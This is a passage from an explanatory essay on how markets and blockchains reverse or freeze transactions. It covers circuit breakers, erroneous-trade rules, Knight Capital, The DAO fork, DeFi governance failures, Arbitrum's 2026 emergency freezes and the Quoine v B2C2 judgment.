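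In July 2016 an advisory subcommittee suggested raising the first US threshold to 10 per cent, citing evidence that selling pressure in China had grown as losses neared 7 per cent. The working group on the 2020 halts disagreed. It pointed out that the S&P 500 fell by 6.07 per cent on 11 March 2020 and then rebounded before reaching the 7 per cent threshold. On the four days with halts, the index kept falling after trading resumed, to lows of between 8.01 and 12.18 per cent, and the group concluded that the index had settled at levels unrelated to either threshold.

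Where prices settled after the halts reveals little about the magnet effect, which concerns how fast prices move as they approach a halt. On three of the four days, trading halted so early that there was hardly any approach to study. The reversal on 11 March is more relevant, but it is only one day. The US data therefore show no sign of a strong magnet effect at 7 per cent, but they can't rule out a modest one.

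### South Korea's record year

South Korea's exchange used its circuit breaker far more often in 2026 than the United States ever has. The rule stops trading for 20 minutes when an index has been down by 8 per cent for more than a minute, and again at 15 per cent. A ten-minute auction follows each halt, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). On 6 November the main index, the KOSPI, fell by more than 8 per cent within three minutes of opening. This triggered the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, as reported in The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

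Korea also has a milder measure called a *sidecar*. When futures on the main index move 5 per cent and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends computerised *program trading* in that direction for five minutes. Ordinary orders continue. By late September the main market had had 49 sidecars in 2026, against 26 in all of 2008, during the global financial crisis, as reported by Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*

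*Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) describes two days in late July when a sidecar took effect, prices kept falling and a full circuit breaker followed. Critics argued that traders rush to place orders before a sidecar begins, and that orders pile up during the five-minute sidecar and then flood in. Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics, replied that the market had overheated and that some correction was inevitable. On this view, the sidecars should not be blamed for a fall they could not have prevented.

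Shin's reply is persuasive about the direction of the market. The KOSPI fell from about 8,200 at the time of a circuit breaker on 26 June to below 5,000 by 6 November. Short trading breaks could not have prevented a decline that large, and are not meant to. The critics' complaint about timing is a separate issue, and counting sidecars cannot settle it, because a turbulent year would produce many of them whether or not they made trading worse.

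The United States introduced sidecars in 1988 and dropped them in 1999 after the SEC found that halts could make it harder for the market to find the right price. Hong Kong uses a gentler rule. When a major stock moves too far from its price five minutes earlier, it can trade only within a fixed band for the next five minutes. According to The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026), the Korean government announced plans after the July falls to limit how much of a portfolio ordinary investors could put into leveraged funds, which multiply the daily gains and losses of whatever they track.

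### Cancelling trades after a mistake

A halt does not undo trades already made, but exchanges' rules on *clearly erroneous* trades let staff cancel a trade if its price was obviously wrong. Members accept these rules in advance. A cryptocurrency exchange that cancelled trades without such a right later lost a case in Singapore.

Once the market had closed after the flash crash, officials from the stock exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3 p.m. at a price at least 60 per cent away from the last price before 2:40. This reversed more than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary investors, in about 300 stocks and funds. CME Group did not have to cancel any trades in its stock index futures, where the five-second pause had stopped the price from falling further.

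The reversal was fast and nobody had to apply for it, but the cut-off was arbitrary. For a stock that had been worth $40, the cut-off was $16, so someone who sold at $15.90 got their shares back, while someone who sold at $16.10 lost almost $24 a share. Many trading firms complained that outsiders could not tell how the exchanges had chosen the figure.

Cancellation can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a firm bought shares at $10 during the crash and sold them at $30 a few minutes later. The purchase is 75 per cent below $40, so the exchanges cancel it. The sale is only 25 per cent below, so it stands. The firm has now sold shares it doesn't own and must buy them at $40, losing $10 on each. The joint staff report found that fear of such cancellations was one factor in firms' decisions about whether to keep trading that afternoon. Firms that cannot predict which trades the exchanges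 will cancel may therefore stop buying when buyers are most needed.

In September 2010 the SEC approved more objective rules for cancelling mistaken trades. When a mistake affected a single stock, exchanges could generally cancel trades that were at least 10 per cent away from the reference price if the stock cost up to $25, 5 per cent away if it cost more than $25 and up to $50, and 3 per cent away if it cost more than $50. If an event affected 20 or more stocks, the trades had to be at least 30 per cent away. The higher threshold made trades in large events harder to cancel but gave firms more certainty about which trades would stand.

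An exchange's own error can lead to trading halts. On 24 January 2023, the NYSE's opening auctions failed in many stocks because staff had left a backup system running. The main system acted as if the auctions had already happened and went straight to continuous trading. Some well-known companies' shares swung wildly, and limit-up limit-down pauses followed. The NYSE cancelled more than 4,000 trades in about 250 stocks, and its members could claim limited compensation for other losses.

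### Why most of Knight Capital's trades stood

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares and handled many orders from retail brokers. On 1 August 2012 it started using new software to route orders, but a technician had not installed it on one of eight servers. That server still contained a program that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new orders activated it. The program no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept trading.

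In about 45 minutes, Knight sent more than four million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million. Its staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program on those servers as well. They could change or switch off their own system but had no tested procedure for doing so.

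Knight wanted the trades cancelled. Because the error affected far more than 20 stocks, the exchanges applied the 30 per cent threshold for cancellation. Only six stocks had moved that far, so the exchanges cancelled the qualifying trades in those six and let the rest stand. Trading halts also did little to help. They respond to large price movements, and most of Knight's mistaken orders moved prices too little to trigger one, although the combined losses were enough to threaten the firm.

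Enforcing the millions of trades that nobody at Knight intended protected the people on the other side, who had traded in good faith at plausible prices. Many had probably already used the money or resold the shares. It also made the firm that had deployed the faulty software pay for the error. In Robodebt and in Michigan, the cost of an agency's error fell first on the people it had wrongly accused, who often had to appeal to get anything back. Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days and merged with a competitor, Getco, the following year. In October 2013 the SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate controls on its access to the market.

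## The DAO and the reversal of its losses in 2016

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a public blockchain. In June 2016, about three weeks after it finished raising money, someone exploited a flaw in the program and took roughly a third of its assets. Unlike a stock exchange, The DAO had no rule for cancelling mistaken transactions and nobody with the power to cancel them. Its members could still get their money back, because most of the people who ran Ethereum switched to software that returned it.

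### Blockchains, smart contracts and forks

The computers that maintain a blockchain's ledger all update it by the same rules, so no single operator can alter an entry. On Ethereum in 2016, *miners* grouped transactions into blocks and added them to the chain. They earned *ether*, Ethereum's currency, partly from a fee called *gas* that users paid for the computation their transactions needed.

Besides holding assets, a smart contract can issue *tokens*, which people can hold and trade and which may carry rights such as a vote. A *decentralized autonomous organization*, or DAO, keeps its treasury in smart contracts and lets token holders vote on how to spend it. The DAO was one such organization and used the generic term as its name.

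The network's rules are software, and people can replace them. A *soft fork* tightens the rules, so computers running the old software still accept the new blocks. A *hard fork* allows something the old rules forbid, so computers running the old software reject blocks that contain it. If some people keep using the old software, the chain splits in two.

### A fund without managers

Slock.it, a technology company, wrote The DAO's code. Investors bought tokens with ether during a 28-day sale that ended on 28 May 2016. By 21 May the fund had raised $150 million from about 11,000 people, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

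Any member could propose a project for the fund to pay for, and members voted in proportion to their tokens. The DAO Wiki, which promoted the fund, listed among the fund's advantages token holders' control of all the money from the first day and its "immutable" code. This protected members from a dishonest manager, but nobody could correct a flaw or stop a payment. Many later smart contracts give someone emergency power to do that.

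Under the terms of the sale, the code prevailed over any description of The DAO that conflicted with it. A disclaimer on the DAO Wiki likewise said that the tokens could be used only under the terms of the smart contract. But the programmers had also cautioned that "contract" was just a programming term and did not mean the code was a legally binding agreement, so both sides in the later argument could quote the project's documents.

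### How the ether left

A member who disagreed with the majority could leave through a function called "split", which moved their share of the ether into a new *child DAO*. The code sent the ether before reducing the member's balance. The attacker used a program that received a payment and requested another before the first request had finished.

Suppose a member was entitled to 10 ether. The DAO sent 10, and the member's program immediately requested another withdrawal. The balance still showed 10, so The DAO sent another 10. After 20 rounds, the member had 200 ether, and the code only then reduced the balance to zero. Reducing the balance before paying would have prevented this.

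Developers had known about this type of bug at least five days before the attack. According to the security company WithSecure (2016), Stephan Tual, one of The DAO's creators, wrote on 12 June that a similar project had the flaw but that The DAO was not at risk. On 17 June the attacker took 3.6 million ether in a few hours. Exchanges stopped withdrawals, and the price of ether fell from $21 to $15, Finextra reported. The usual estimate of the loss, about $53 million, uses the lower price. At $21 the ether would have been worth about $76 million.

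The attacker could not yet spend the stolen ether because it was in a child DAO with its own start-up period. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin calculated that nothing could leave for about 27 days. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016), he proposed using that time to freeze the money. He also advised programmers to limit any single contract to about $10 million, roughly a fifteenth of what The DAO had held, until they had better ways to deal with bugs.

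A group of volunteers then exploited the same flaw to remove the remaining ether, originally worth about $100 million, before another thief could take it. They meant to give it back, but the code could not distinguish their withdrawals from the attacker's.

### Three options

Hacking Distributed (2016), a computer-science blog, compared the choices 11 days after the attack.

| Option | What would happen to the stolen ether | What investors would recover |
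|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The attacker might eventually withdraw it | Between nothing and 70% |
| Soft fork | Miners would freeze it permanently | About 70%, from the volunteers |
| Hard fork | New software would move it to a refund contract | Close to everything |

Developers tried the soft fork first because it would leave past transactions and existing balances unchanged. In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) announced a version of Geth, a widely used Ethereum program, that let miners vote on whether to block withdrawals from The DAO and its child DAOs. Miners voted in favour by lowering the limit on each block's computation, which is measured in gas. If the limit was 4 million gas or less at block 1,800,000, about six days after the announcement, the freeze would begin. Miners who did not update their software were counted as voting against.

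The plan had a serious flaw. A miner often had to run a transaction to find out whether it tried to move The DAO's ether, and if it did, the miner had to discard it and could not collect the fee. Anyone could therefore, without paying a fee, send transactions that did a large amount of pointless computation and ended with a forbidden withdrawal. These could fill the miners' time and leave blocks almost empty. Hacking Distributed pointed this out on 28 June. The same day, Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, told miners how to avoid activating the freeze and said there was no immediate urgency, since no ether could leave before 14 July.

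That left a hard fork or no action. The developers had nearly shut down much of Ethereum while trying to fix one contract. They had time to discover that their first remedy was dangerous only because of the waiting period, which is a good argument for having one.

### Was the code the agreement?

People who believed that "code is law" thought the network should accept any result its rules allowed. Members of The DAO had chosen a fund that no manager or court was supposed to control, and under its terms the code was the whole agreement. Anyone could read the code before buying in. The attacker used a function open to every member, and the code paid out. An open letter in the attacker's name defended the withdrawals with this argument. If the members' intentions could override the code, somebody would have to decide what those intentions were, and the fund's main attraction was that nobody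 had this power.

Opponents of the fork also had reasons to refuse it even if the attacker was a thief. If a majority could move one unpopular person's ether, it could later do the same to a political dissident or a business that a government disliked. A blockchain is most useful to people who can't rely on the goodwill of a majority. A rescue might also encourage investors to put money into carelessly written code, expecting another rescue when it failed.

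Those who called it theft replied that the members had agreed to a way of leaving with their own share, and that none had agreed to let one person take everyone else's. A clause that ranks the code above a description can settle a dispute over a voting deadline, but it is a stretch to read it as permission to exploit a bug that neither the programmers nor the investors knew about. A bank customer does not own the extra notes that a cash machine dispenses by mistake. The fork's supporters could also say that it forced nobody to change software, and that Ethereum's rules had only ever been whatever its users agreed to run. *Secure-by-design smart contract based on dataflow implementations* (2023) sets out both positions and describes the fork as a compromise to preserve a young project in an existential crisis.

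The second argument is more convincing on who deserved the ether, because the attacker, unlike the taxpayer in *Pintarich* or the firms that traded with Knight Capital, had not relied on the result in good faith. The worry about precedent is harder to dismiss. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) raises the question of who would be responsible if voters approved a later fork based on false information, since nobody could technically undo it.

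### How Ethereum chose

The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit organisation that supports Ethereum's development, said that neither it nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. On 15 July, Wilcke announced in *To fork or not to fork* (2016) that Geth's developers would consult an informal poll called Carbonvote. Ether holders voted from their own accounts, and the poll weighted each vote by the ether in the account. Accounts holding 87.28 per cent of the participating ether voted in favour, but turnout was low. Low turnout is still common in votes weighted by tokens. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) found that in the median DAO, recent votes drew about 4.3 per cent of the token supply.

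The timetable was also tight. Wilcke set the count for block 1,894,000, about a day after the announcement at the rate miners were then adding blocks. The poll determined whether Geth would support the fork by default, but it did not bind users, who could choose the other setting. A default still matters when many people install an update without studying the dispute behind it.

The developers had more influence than their neutral wording suggests. They wrote the new software, chose the poll and decided what its result would control. Fortune (2016) reported that Ethereum developers had lobbied for the fork. But they could not make the fork succeed alone. Miners, exchanges and the makers of major applications each had to decide which version to join, according to a Quartz article quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records.

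Miners mostly worked in *pools*, which combine computing power and share the earnings. At one large pool, Ethermine, 75 per cent of the vote, weighted by computing power, favoured the fork, but at a smaller one, Ethpool, 65 per cent opposed it. Ethpool's operators supported the fork anyway, because the other major pools did and its members would probably earn nothing on a chain that everyone else had abandoned. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that about 85 per cent of miners were on the new chain when the fork took place on 20 July. Ethpool's decision shows that this figure overstates how many miners wanted the fork, since some were following the side they expected to win.

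The new software made a single exception to Ethereum's rules. At block 1,920,000 it moved about 12 million ether, from both the attacker's child DAO and the volunteers', into a contract that only gave refunds. This was six days after 14 July, the date Lange had given, but that was only the earliest day the attacker could have begun the withdrawal process. Members could exchange every 100 tokens for one ether, the original sale price. The curators The DAO had appointed to oversee it would handle cases this rate did not cover.

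The fork erased no past transactions, although Fortune called it a full rollback. People who had nothing to do with The DAO kept everything they had sent or received since the attack. By contrast, Cronos, a smaller blockchain, discarded nearly two hours of transactions in August 2026 to undo a theft (Daodu, 2026, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*).

The DAO's code therefore bound every participant, including its creators and Ethereum's co-founder, until enough of them agreed to run different code. No one person could override it, and changing the rules required developers, miners and exchanges to act together. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) cites later research in which core developers and large token holders dominated governance that was formally open to everyone.

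This power was also available only to victims who could attract the whole network's attention. Someone who lost $500 to a faulty contract of their own could hardly have asked for a fork of Ethereum. Robodebt's victims could appeal individually, though for years their successes helped no one else, whereas The DAO's 11,000 investors could get a remedy only as a group.

### Ethereum Classic and the refunds

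Some miners and users rejected the fork and continued the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had owned ether before the split now had the same amount on both chains, as ETH on the new one and ETC on the old. The attacker's withdrawals, which the fork had reversed on the new chain, still stood on Ethereum Classic.

After the split, both chains accepted transactions in the same format, so a stranger could copy a payment made on one and repeat it on the other. Someone who sold ETC might lose an equal amount of ETH. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) recommended a contract that separated the two holdings. He also announced that the foundation would concentrate its resources on the forked chain, citing Carbonvote and the number of applications that had moved there. Dissenters kept their coins and their rules but lost most of the developers and services that had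 made the network useful. Their chain was still operating when *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024) surveyed the field.

Refunds began immediately after the fork, which took place 33 days after the attack. Buterin reported that day that the contract had already paid out about 4.5 million ether. Michigan's unemployment agency took years to reverse its false fraud findings, but it had to review tens of thousands of separate cases, while Ethereum's ledger already recorded how many tokens each holder had.

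Members had to claim their refunds, and some never did. In January 2026 about 75,000 ether remained unclaimed, less than 1 per cent of what the fork had moved. Ether's price had risen so much that this remainder was worth over $220 million, more than The DAO had originally raised, according to DL News. The people in charge of the unclaimed ether decided to use it for a fund to improve Ethereum's security. One of them, Griff Green, was still hearing from people with refund claims, Unchained reported.

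### The regulator's view

Before the fork happened, no court ruled on whether it was lawful. The SEC (2017) brought no charges but concluded in July of that year that The DAO's tokens were securities, the legal category that includes company shares. Organisations that sold such tokens to the public therefore had to follow federal securities law, even if they existed only as software.

The SEC reasoned that investors had expected to profit from other people's work, mainly that of Slock.it and the curators. Voting gave the investors little control, partly because the investors were numerous, scattered and largely anonymous to one another. This contradicted the claim that token holders ran the fund themselves. Investors and programmers also cannot exempt a sale from securities law by agreeing, as The DAO's terms provided, that the code prevails. Such a clause may discourage members from suing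 one another over a bad result, but it probably can't stop them. The SEC's conclusion did not settle whether the attacker had a right to the ether.

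## Overriding smart contracts since 2016

The 2016 fork rescued The DAO's members because most of the Ethereum network changed its software for them. Later projects could not expect the same help, so their designers had to decide in advance who, if anyone, could step in. Losses at Compound, MakerDAO and Beanstalk between 2020 and 2022 exposed weaknesses in three different arrangements.

### Compound's overpayments

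Compound is a program on Ethereum that lends cryptocurrency. It rewards lenders and borrowers with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the code. At the end of September 2021, a change they had approved to how the program shared out rewards took effect, but a wrong comparison sign in the new code made the program pay some users far too much. The contract held about 280,000 COMP, worth more than $80 million, that it could pay out by mistake.

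Members noticed within hours but could not stop the payments. Every change to the code required a two-day review, a three-day vote and another two-day wait. A small group could pause some functions, such as new borrowing, but nobody could pause the rewards. On 3 October somebody used a routine function, open to anyone, that moved roughly 202,000 more COMP into the faulty contract. A corrected version took effect in the second week of October.

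Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, asked people to return the excess COMP and keep 10 per cent as a reward. He threatened to report those who didn't to the US tax authority, then apologised for the "bone-headed" message. By 3 October users had sent back about 117,000 COMP, but the code provided no way to reclaim the rest.

The delay exists so that members can inspect a change before it takes effect, and withdraw their money if they dislike it. But nobody caught the bug while the faulty change went through the seven-day process, and the same process then slowed the repair. A power to pause rewards for a week would have limited the loss without letting anyone redirect the money.

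### MakerDAO's auctions without bidders

MakerDAO issued a currency called dai, which it tried to keep worth one dollar. To borrow dai, people locked up ether worth at least 150 per cent of the loan. If the ether's value fell below that level, the program auctioned it to recover the debt and a 13 per cent penalty, and the borrower got back whatever was left. If a borrower owed 100 dai and their ether had fallen to just under $150, the auction should have raised 113 dai and left them with about $37 in ether.

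On 12 March 2020, as investors panicked over COVID-19, ether lost more than 40 per cent of its value in a day. So many people tried to use Ethereum that most automated bidders could not get their bids through. An auction could close after ten minutes without a new bid, and the code set no minimum price. A few bidders faced no competition and won by offering nothing or almost nothing. In the example, the woman would have lost her $37, and nobody would have repaid the 100 dai. Bidders who offered zero won about $8.3 million of ether.

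Holders of MKR, the token that governs MakerDAO, soon lengthened the bidding period to six hours. They could also have shut down the whole system, though they did not. But nobody could cancel a finished auction the way US stock exchanges had cancelled trades after the flash crash. The failed auctions left a shortfall of more than 5 million dai, which the program covered by creating and selling new MKR. This reduced existing holders' share of the total.

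Borrowers wanted compensation because they had understood that a liquidation would cost them 13 per cent, not all their collateral. Opponents answered that the code had worked as published, that anyone who borrows against ether risks a crash, and that MKR holders had already paid for the shortfall. The borrowers had the better case. They had accepted the risk that ether would fall, but an auction that sells ether for nothing is a design fault, and only MKR holders could have fixed it.

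MKR holders also decided the claim, and in September 2020 they voted against compensation, which would have come at their expense. One borrower, Peter Johnson, had sued in California that April for about $28 million, and a federal judge sent the case to arbitration, also in September. MakerDAO later adopted auctions in which the price starts high and falls until somebody buys, which makes it much less likely that collateral will sell for nothing.

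### Beanstalk's borrowed majority

MakerDAO's votes came too late to help, while at Beanstalk, another project that tried to keep a currency near one dollar, a vote took effect too soon. Depositors got votes in proportion to the assets they put in. Under an emergency procedure, a two-thirds majority could carry out a proposal one day after it was submitted, with no further wait after the vote.

On 17 April 2022 an attacker took out about $1 billion in *flash loans*, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. The loans briefly gave the attacker more than two thirds of the votes in the Beanstalk project, enough to approve a proposal that handed over the project's assets. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The attacker kept a little under $80 million after repaying the loans, partly because some of the loss was in Beanstalk's own currency, which collapsed.

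The vote was valid under the code, like the withdrawals from The DAO. Members had had a day to read the proposal, but no one had a veto. Compound already had a simple protection against this. It counted only the tokens people held before voting began. A delay before the vote took effect would also have helped, by letting members withdraw their deposits.

The developers tried to borrow $77 million to replace the stolen assets but raised far less. When they relaunched Beanstalk in August 2022, a group of keyholders carried out the results of votes, so a majority could no longer act on its own.

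### Who sits on Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum gives emergency power to a Security Council of 12 elected people, whereas Beanstalk's emergency procedure gave it to whoever had the most votes at that moment. Arbitrum One is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there. Holders of its token, ARB, govern it through Arbitrum DAO, whose constitution sets up the council.

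Token holders elect the council in two groups of six, and the constitution limits how many members may come from one organisation. Nine of the 12 must sign an emergency action, which then takes effect without a vote or waiting period. The council must explain the action publicly afterwards. Token holders can remove a member by a large majority, as can nine members of the council. The council can also make routine upgrades, but these take effect after a delay that gives users time to leave.

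The constitution reserves emergency action for serious security threats, but with nine signatures the council has the technical power to replace the contracts on which the whole network depends. In 2026 it used this power twice to move cryptocurrency out of an address without the key that normally controls the address.

### The KelpDAO ether

KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH, which represents ether that people have deposited to earn rewards. On 18 April 2026 attackers tricked its *bridge*, a program for moving value between blockchains, into releasing 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, that were not backed by deposited ether. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the bridge needed only one verifier to confirm a message. The attackers used the unbacked rsETH as security to borrow about $236 million in ether,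 mostly from the lending service Aave.

Some of that ether ended up on Arbitrum. On 21 April the Security Council froze 30,765.67 ether, then worth about $71 million. The council's forum post, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes how the council changed the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, so that a transfer appeared to come from the thief's address, and restored the contract in the same transaction. According to the post, only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release the ether from the address that received it.

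Releasing money takes far longer than freezing it. Under the first proposal for the KelpDAO ether, reproduced by the voting platform Goverland, the release was expected to take about 49 days.

| Stage | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Forum discussion | 7 days |
| Preliminary vote | 7 days |
| Wait before the binding vote | 3 days |
| Binding vote | 14 days |
| Waiting period on Arbitrum | 8 days |
| Confirmation on Ethereum | At least 7 days |
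| Waiting period on Ethereum | 3 days |

The proposal would have sent the ether to DeFi United, a relief fund for victims of the exploit. Delegates, who vote on behalf of other token holders, disagreed about how fast to move, because some users' costs were rising daily. One delegate suggested skipping the preliminary vote and using part of the time saved for more discussion. The vote went ahead, and 182.2 million votes, or 90.96 per cent, were in favour, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). About 9 per cent abstained. One abstaining delegate said the legal risk was too great.

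That risk had become real on 1 May, when Charlie Gerstein, a lawyer, posted a restraining notice in the forum thread about the proposal. A federal court in New York had allowed him to serve it on the DAO this way. He represented families with three unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea, worth more than $877 million in total according to Unchained. The families argued that they could collect the ether because North Korean hackers had carried out the exploit, which made the ether North Korean property.

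A reply in the same thread, *[Constitutional] AIP*, objected that a thief does not become the owner of what he steals. This seems right as a general rule, and if a thief gets no title, his creditors should get none either. The families had also suffered a terrible wrong, but paying them from this ether would have moved the loss to KelpDAO's and Aave's users. The claim was possible only because the council had acted, since neither group of victims could reach the ether while the thief controlled it.

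Aave LLC, a US company linked to the lending service, asked the court on 4 May to lift the notice. Judge Margaret Garnett heard the motion two days later, and on 8 May she allowed the token holders to vote on sending the ether to Aave LLC. After any transfer, the restraint would apply to the company, which could not spend the ether without the court's permission. Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026) stressed in their amended proposal, *[Constitutional] AIP*, that voting would not breach the notice. Judge Garnett had not yet decided who should finally get the ether.

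The amended plan would also put a single company in control of the money, under a court's supervision. The first version would have required three of four keyholders from different organisations to approve any payment. The Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, urged the DAO to continue, and the binding vote opened.

L2BEAT's governance team, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, voted in favour and wrote that the court had not compelled the DAO to act, so the vote set no worrying precedent. This is only partly convincing, because although nobody ordered the token holders to vote yes, the notice had blocked the plan they preferred. Another participant compared the proposal with the code that would carry it out and found 0.05 ether missing. The difference, about $100 on a transfer then worth $65 million, was probably a transaction fee. The sum was trivial, but Compound would have benefited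 from an equally close review of its code in 2021.

The victims did not depend entirely on the frozen ether. DeFi United had secured more than $300 million by the end of April, and Aave expected to borrow replacement funds while the court deliberated.

### The Binance assets

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange. Companies that issue *stablecoins*, tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, began blocking stolen balances within an hour. According to the analysis firm Elliptic, about 44 per cent of the total was soon frozen (Basis Desk, *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds*, 2026). Private issuers, which can freeze their own tokens without a vote, did most of this.

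Arbitrum's council acted within about a day of the theft, using the same method as in April. It moved 8,426 ether and 74.56 million ARB, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). Together these were worth about $30 million, less than 0.5 per cent of what the thieves took.

The stolen ARB also carried voting rights. It amounted to almost half of the 150 million tokens needed for a valid vote on changes to Arbitrum's constitution or core code. The thief could in principle have used it to influence the DAO's decisions, including any about the stolen money.

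On 5 November, Binance asked for the assets back. Three of its companies offered unlimited cover for legal claims against the foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, which developed Arbitrum. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, in *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), also reported that the plan would pause if a court order prevented the transfer. Council members and voters might have wanted the legal cover because of the North Korean creditors' earlier claim.

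By 2 December, 160.6 million ARB had been cast in favour, enough to make the vote valid, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on 4 December. At least 18 days must pass after a yes vote, so Binance could not receive anything before 22 December, almost eight weeks after the theft and a longer wait than for the 2016 fork. The delay also exposes the owner to price changes. Ether fell from about $2,250 on 2 November to $1,580 a month later, cutting the value of the frozen ether by some $5.7 million.

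In November, courts in Abu Dhabi granted Binance a worldwide freezing order covering $6.5 billion and ordered 18 companies to keep stolen assets frozen, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026). On 1 December, Judge William Stone approved a six-week deadline for the return of assets. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reported that Binance was seeking handover orders against 11 defendants and had reached an agreement in principle with the Arbitrum Foundation. Binance must keep whatever it recovers separate from its own money until the court decides who owns it.

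A US court has also authorised the seizure or restraint of more than $1.2 billion from the theft, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026).

### Rescue and the power to seize

Many replies to the council's April post thanked it. One person wrote that waiting for a full vote would have meant losing all the ether, which is almost certainly true, since a thief can empty an address in minutes. The council took the decision seriously. Griff Green, a member quoted by Travers Smith, described "countless hours of debates", and law enforcement gave its views. Green also helps to look after The DAO's unclaimed ether.

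The emergency power also has real safeguards. Nine people have to agree, their actions are public, and token holders decide where the money goes. One person replied that this was a middle path between no emergency power and giving one person unlimited control.

But Robby Greenfield pointed out in another reply that the code did not limit the power to thieves. If the council can make a transfer appear to come from a hacker's address, it can do so for any address on the network. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, raised similar doubts after the October freeze. The council could probably also release the assets without the required vote, since Binance's proposal would use the same kind of temporary change to move them out again. Its members refrain because of the rules and to protect their reputations.

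Travers Smith accepts that the power was part of Arbitrum's design but notes that users may not have known about it. The firm also warns that investigators could trace stolen assets to the wrong address. Arbitrum has no quick appeal, so an innocent person whose savings the council had frozen might have to win over token holders in a process that takes seven weeks, or find a court with jurisdiction. They would also have to prove that the money was theirs while unable to use it.

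Emergency powers are also a target for attackers. On 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the KelpDAO exploit, attackers took about $285 million in 12 minutes from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. According to Travers Smith, the attackers had spent time winning the trust of Drift's staff and had obtained what amounted to open-ended approval from its Security Council. Arbitrum's requirement of nine out of 12 signatures makes such an attack harder, but having more keyholders also gives attackers more people to deceive.

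On balance, the two freezes seem justified. Both followed large thefts that nobody defended, and both left the final decision to others. They are a poor guide to harder cases, such as a disputed trade, a sanctioned charity or a government's request to freeze a critic's money. In April several forum users asked the council to publish criteria for using its power, and in May a delegate asked for a standing policy on frozen assets. Criteria would help most if affected people also had a fast way to object.

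### Quoine and trades between programs

Someone who is able to undo a transaction may not have the right to do so, as Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, learned after an accident in April 2017. Quoine had changed some passwords but failed to update one of its systems, so its platform stopped receiving prices from other exchanges and very few orders remained. Its software then calculated that two customers no longer had enough collateral for their loans, and bought ether for them at whatever price was available.

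B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that set prices without human involvement. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there was too little market information. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received roughly 12.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described a completed order as irreversible. It had published a document that reserved a right to cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the trial judge found that the document had never become part of its contract with B2C2. Unlike US stock exchanges, Quoine had no agreed right to cancel.

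Quoine therefore relied on the law of mistake. A court can set aside a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other knew it. No person on either side knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote its program until the trades took place. They focused on him because the program always gave the same output for the same input, so it only carried out what he had decided. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions and had not expected to profit from another trader's mistake. Quoine had therefore broken its contract, and B2C2 was entitled to damages.

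Lord Mance, a former British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He thought the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing these trades. In his view, such a trader would have known immediately that something had gone badly wrong, so he would have let the reversal stand.

The majority's rule is more predictable, and it stops an exchange from giving itself the power to cancel trades after they are made. It also lets a firm keep an absurd windfall if its programmer did not foresee the situation. Mance's test gives a fairer result on these facts, and B2C2 had not relied on the trades for long. But judges would have to decide case by case how bad a price must be to justify cancelling a trade, and a published rule on erroneous trades sets that threshold better.

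### Code that somebody can change, and code that nobody can

A court can order a person who controls code to use that control. In a 2023 English case described by Travers Smith, a company recovering assets from a $320 million theft obtained an order against Oazo Apps, which ran a lending application called Oasis. Oazo had to retrieve the assets without the holder's key by exploiting a weakness in its own software, a power that, unlike Arbitrum's, existed by accident.

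Bitcoin's developers have resisted a similar duty. In *Tulip Trading*, a company that had lost access to its bitcoin argued that the developers should help it recover the coins. England's Court of Appeal decided in 2023 only that the claim was serious enough for a trial. Travers Smith, which acted in the case, concludes that whether developers owe such a duty depends on how much control they really have. Developers who can do more to help victims will find it harder to argue in court that they are powerless.

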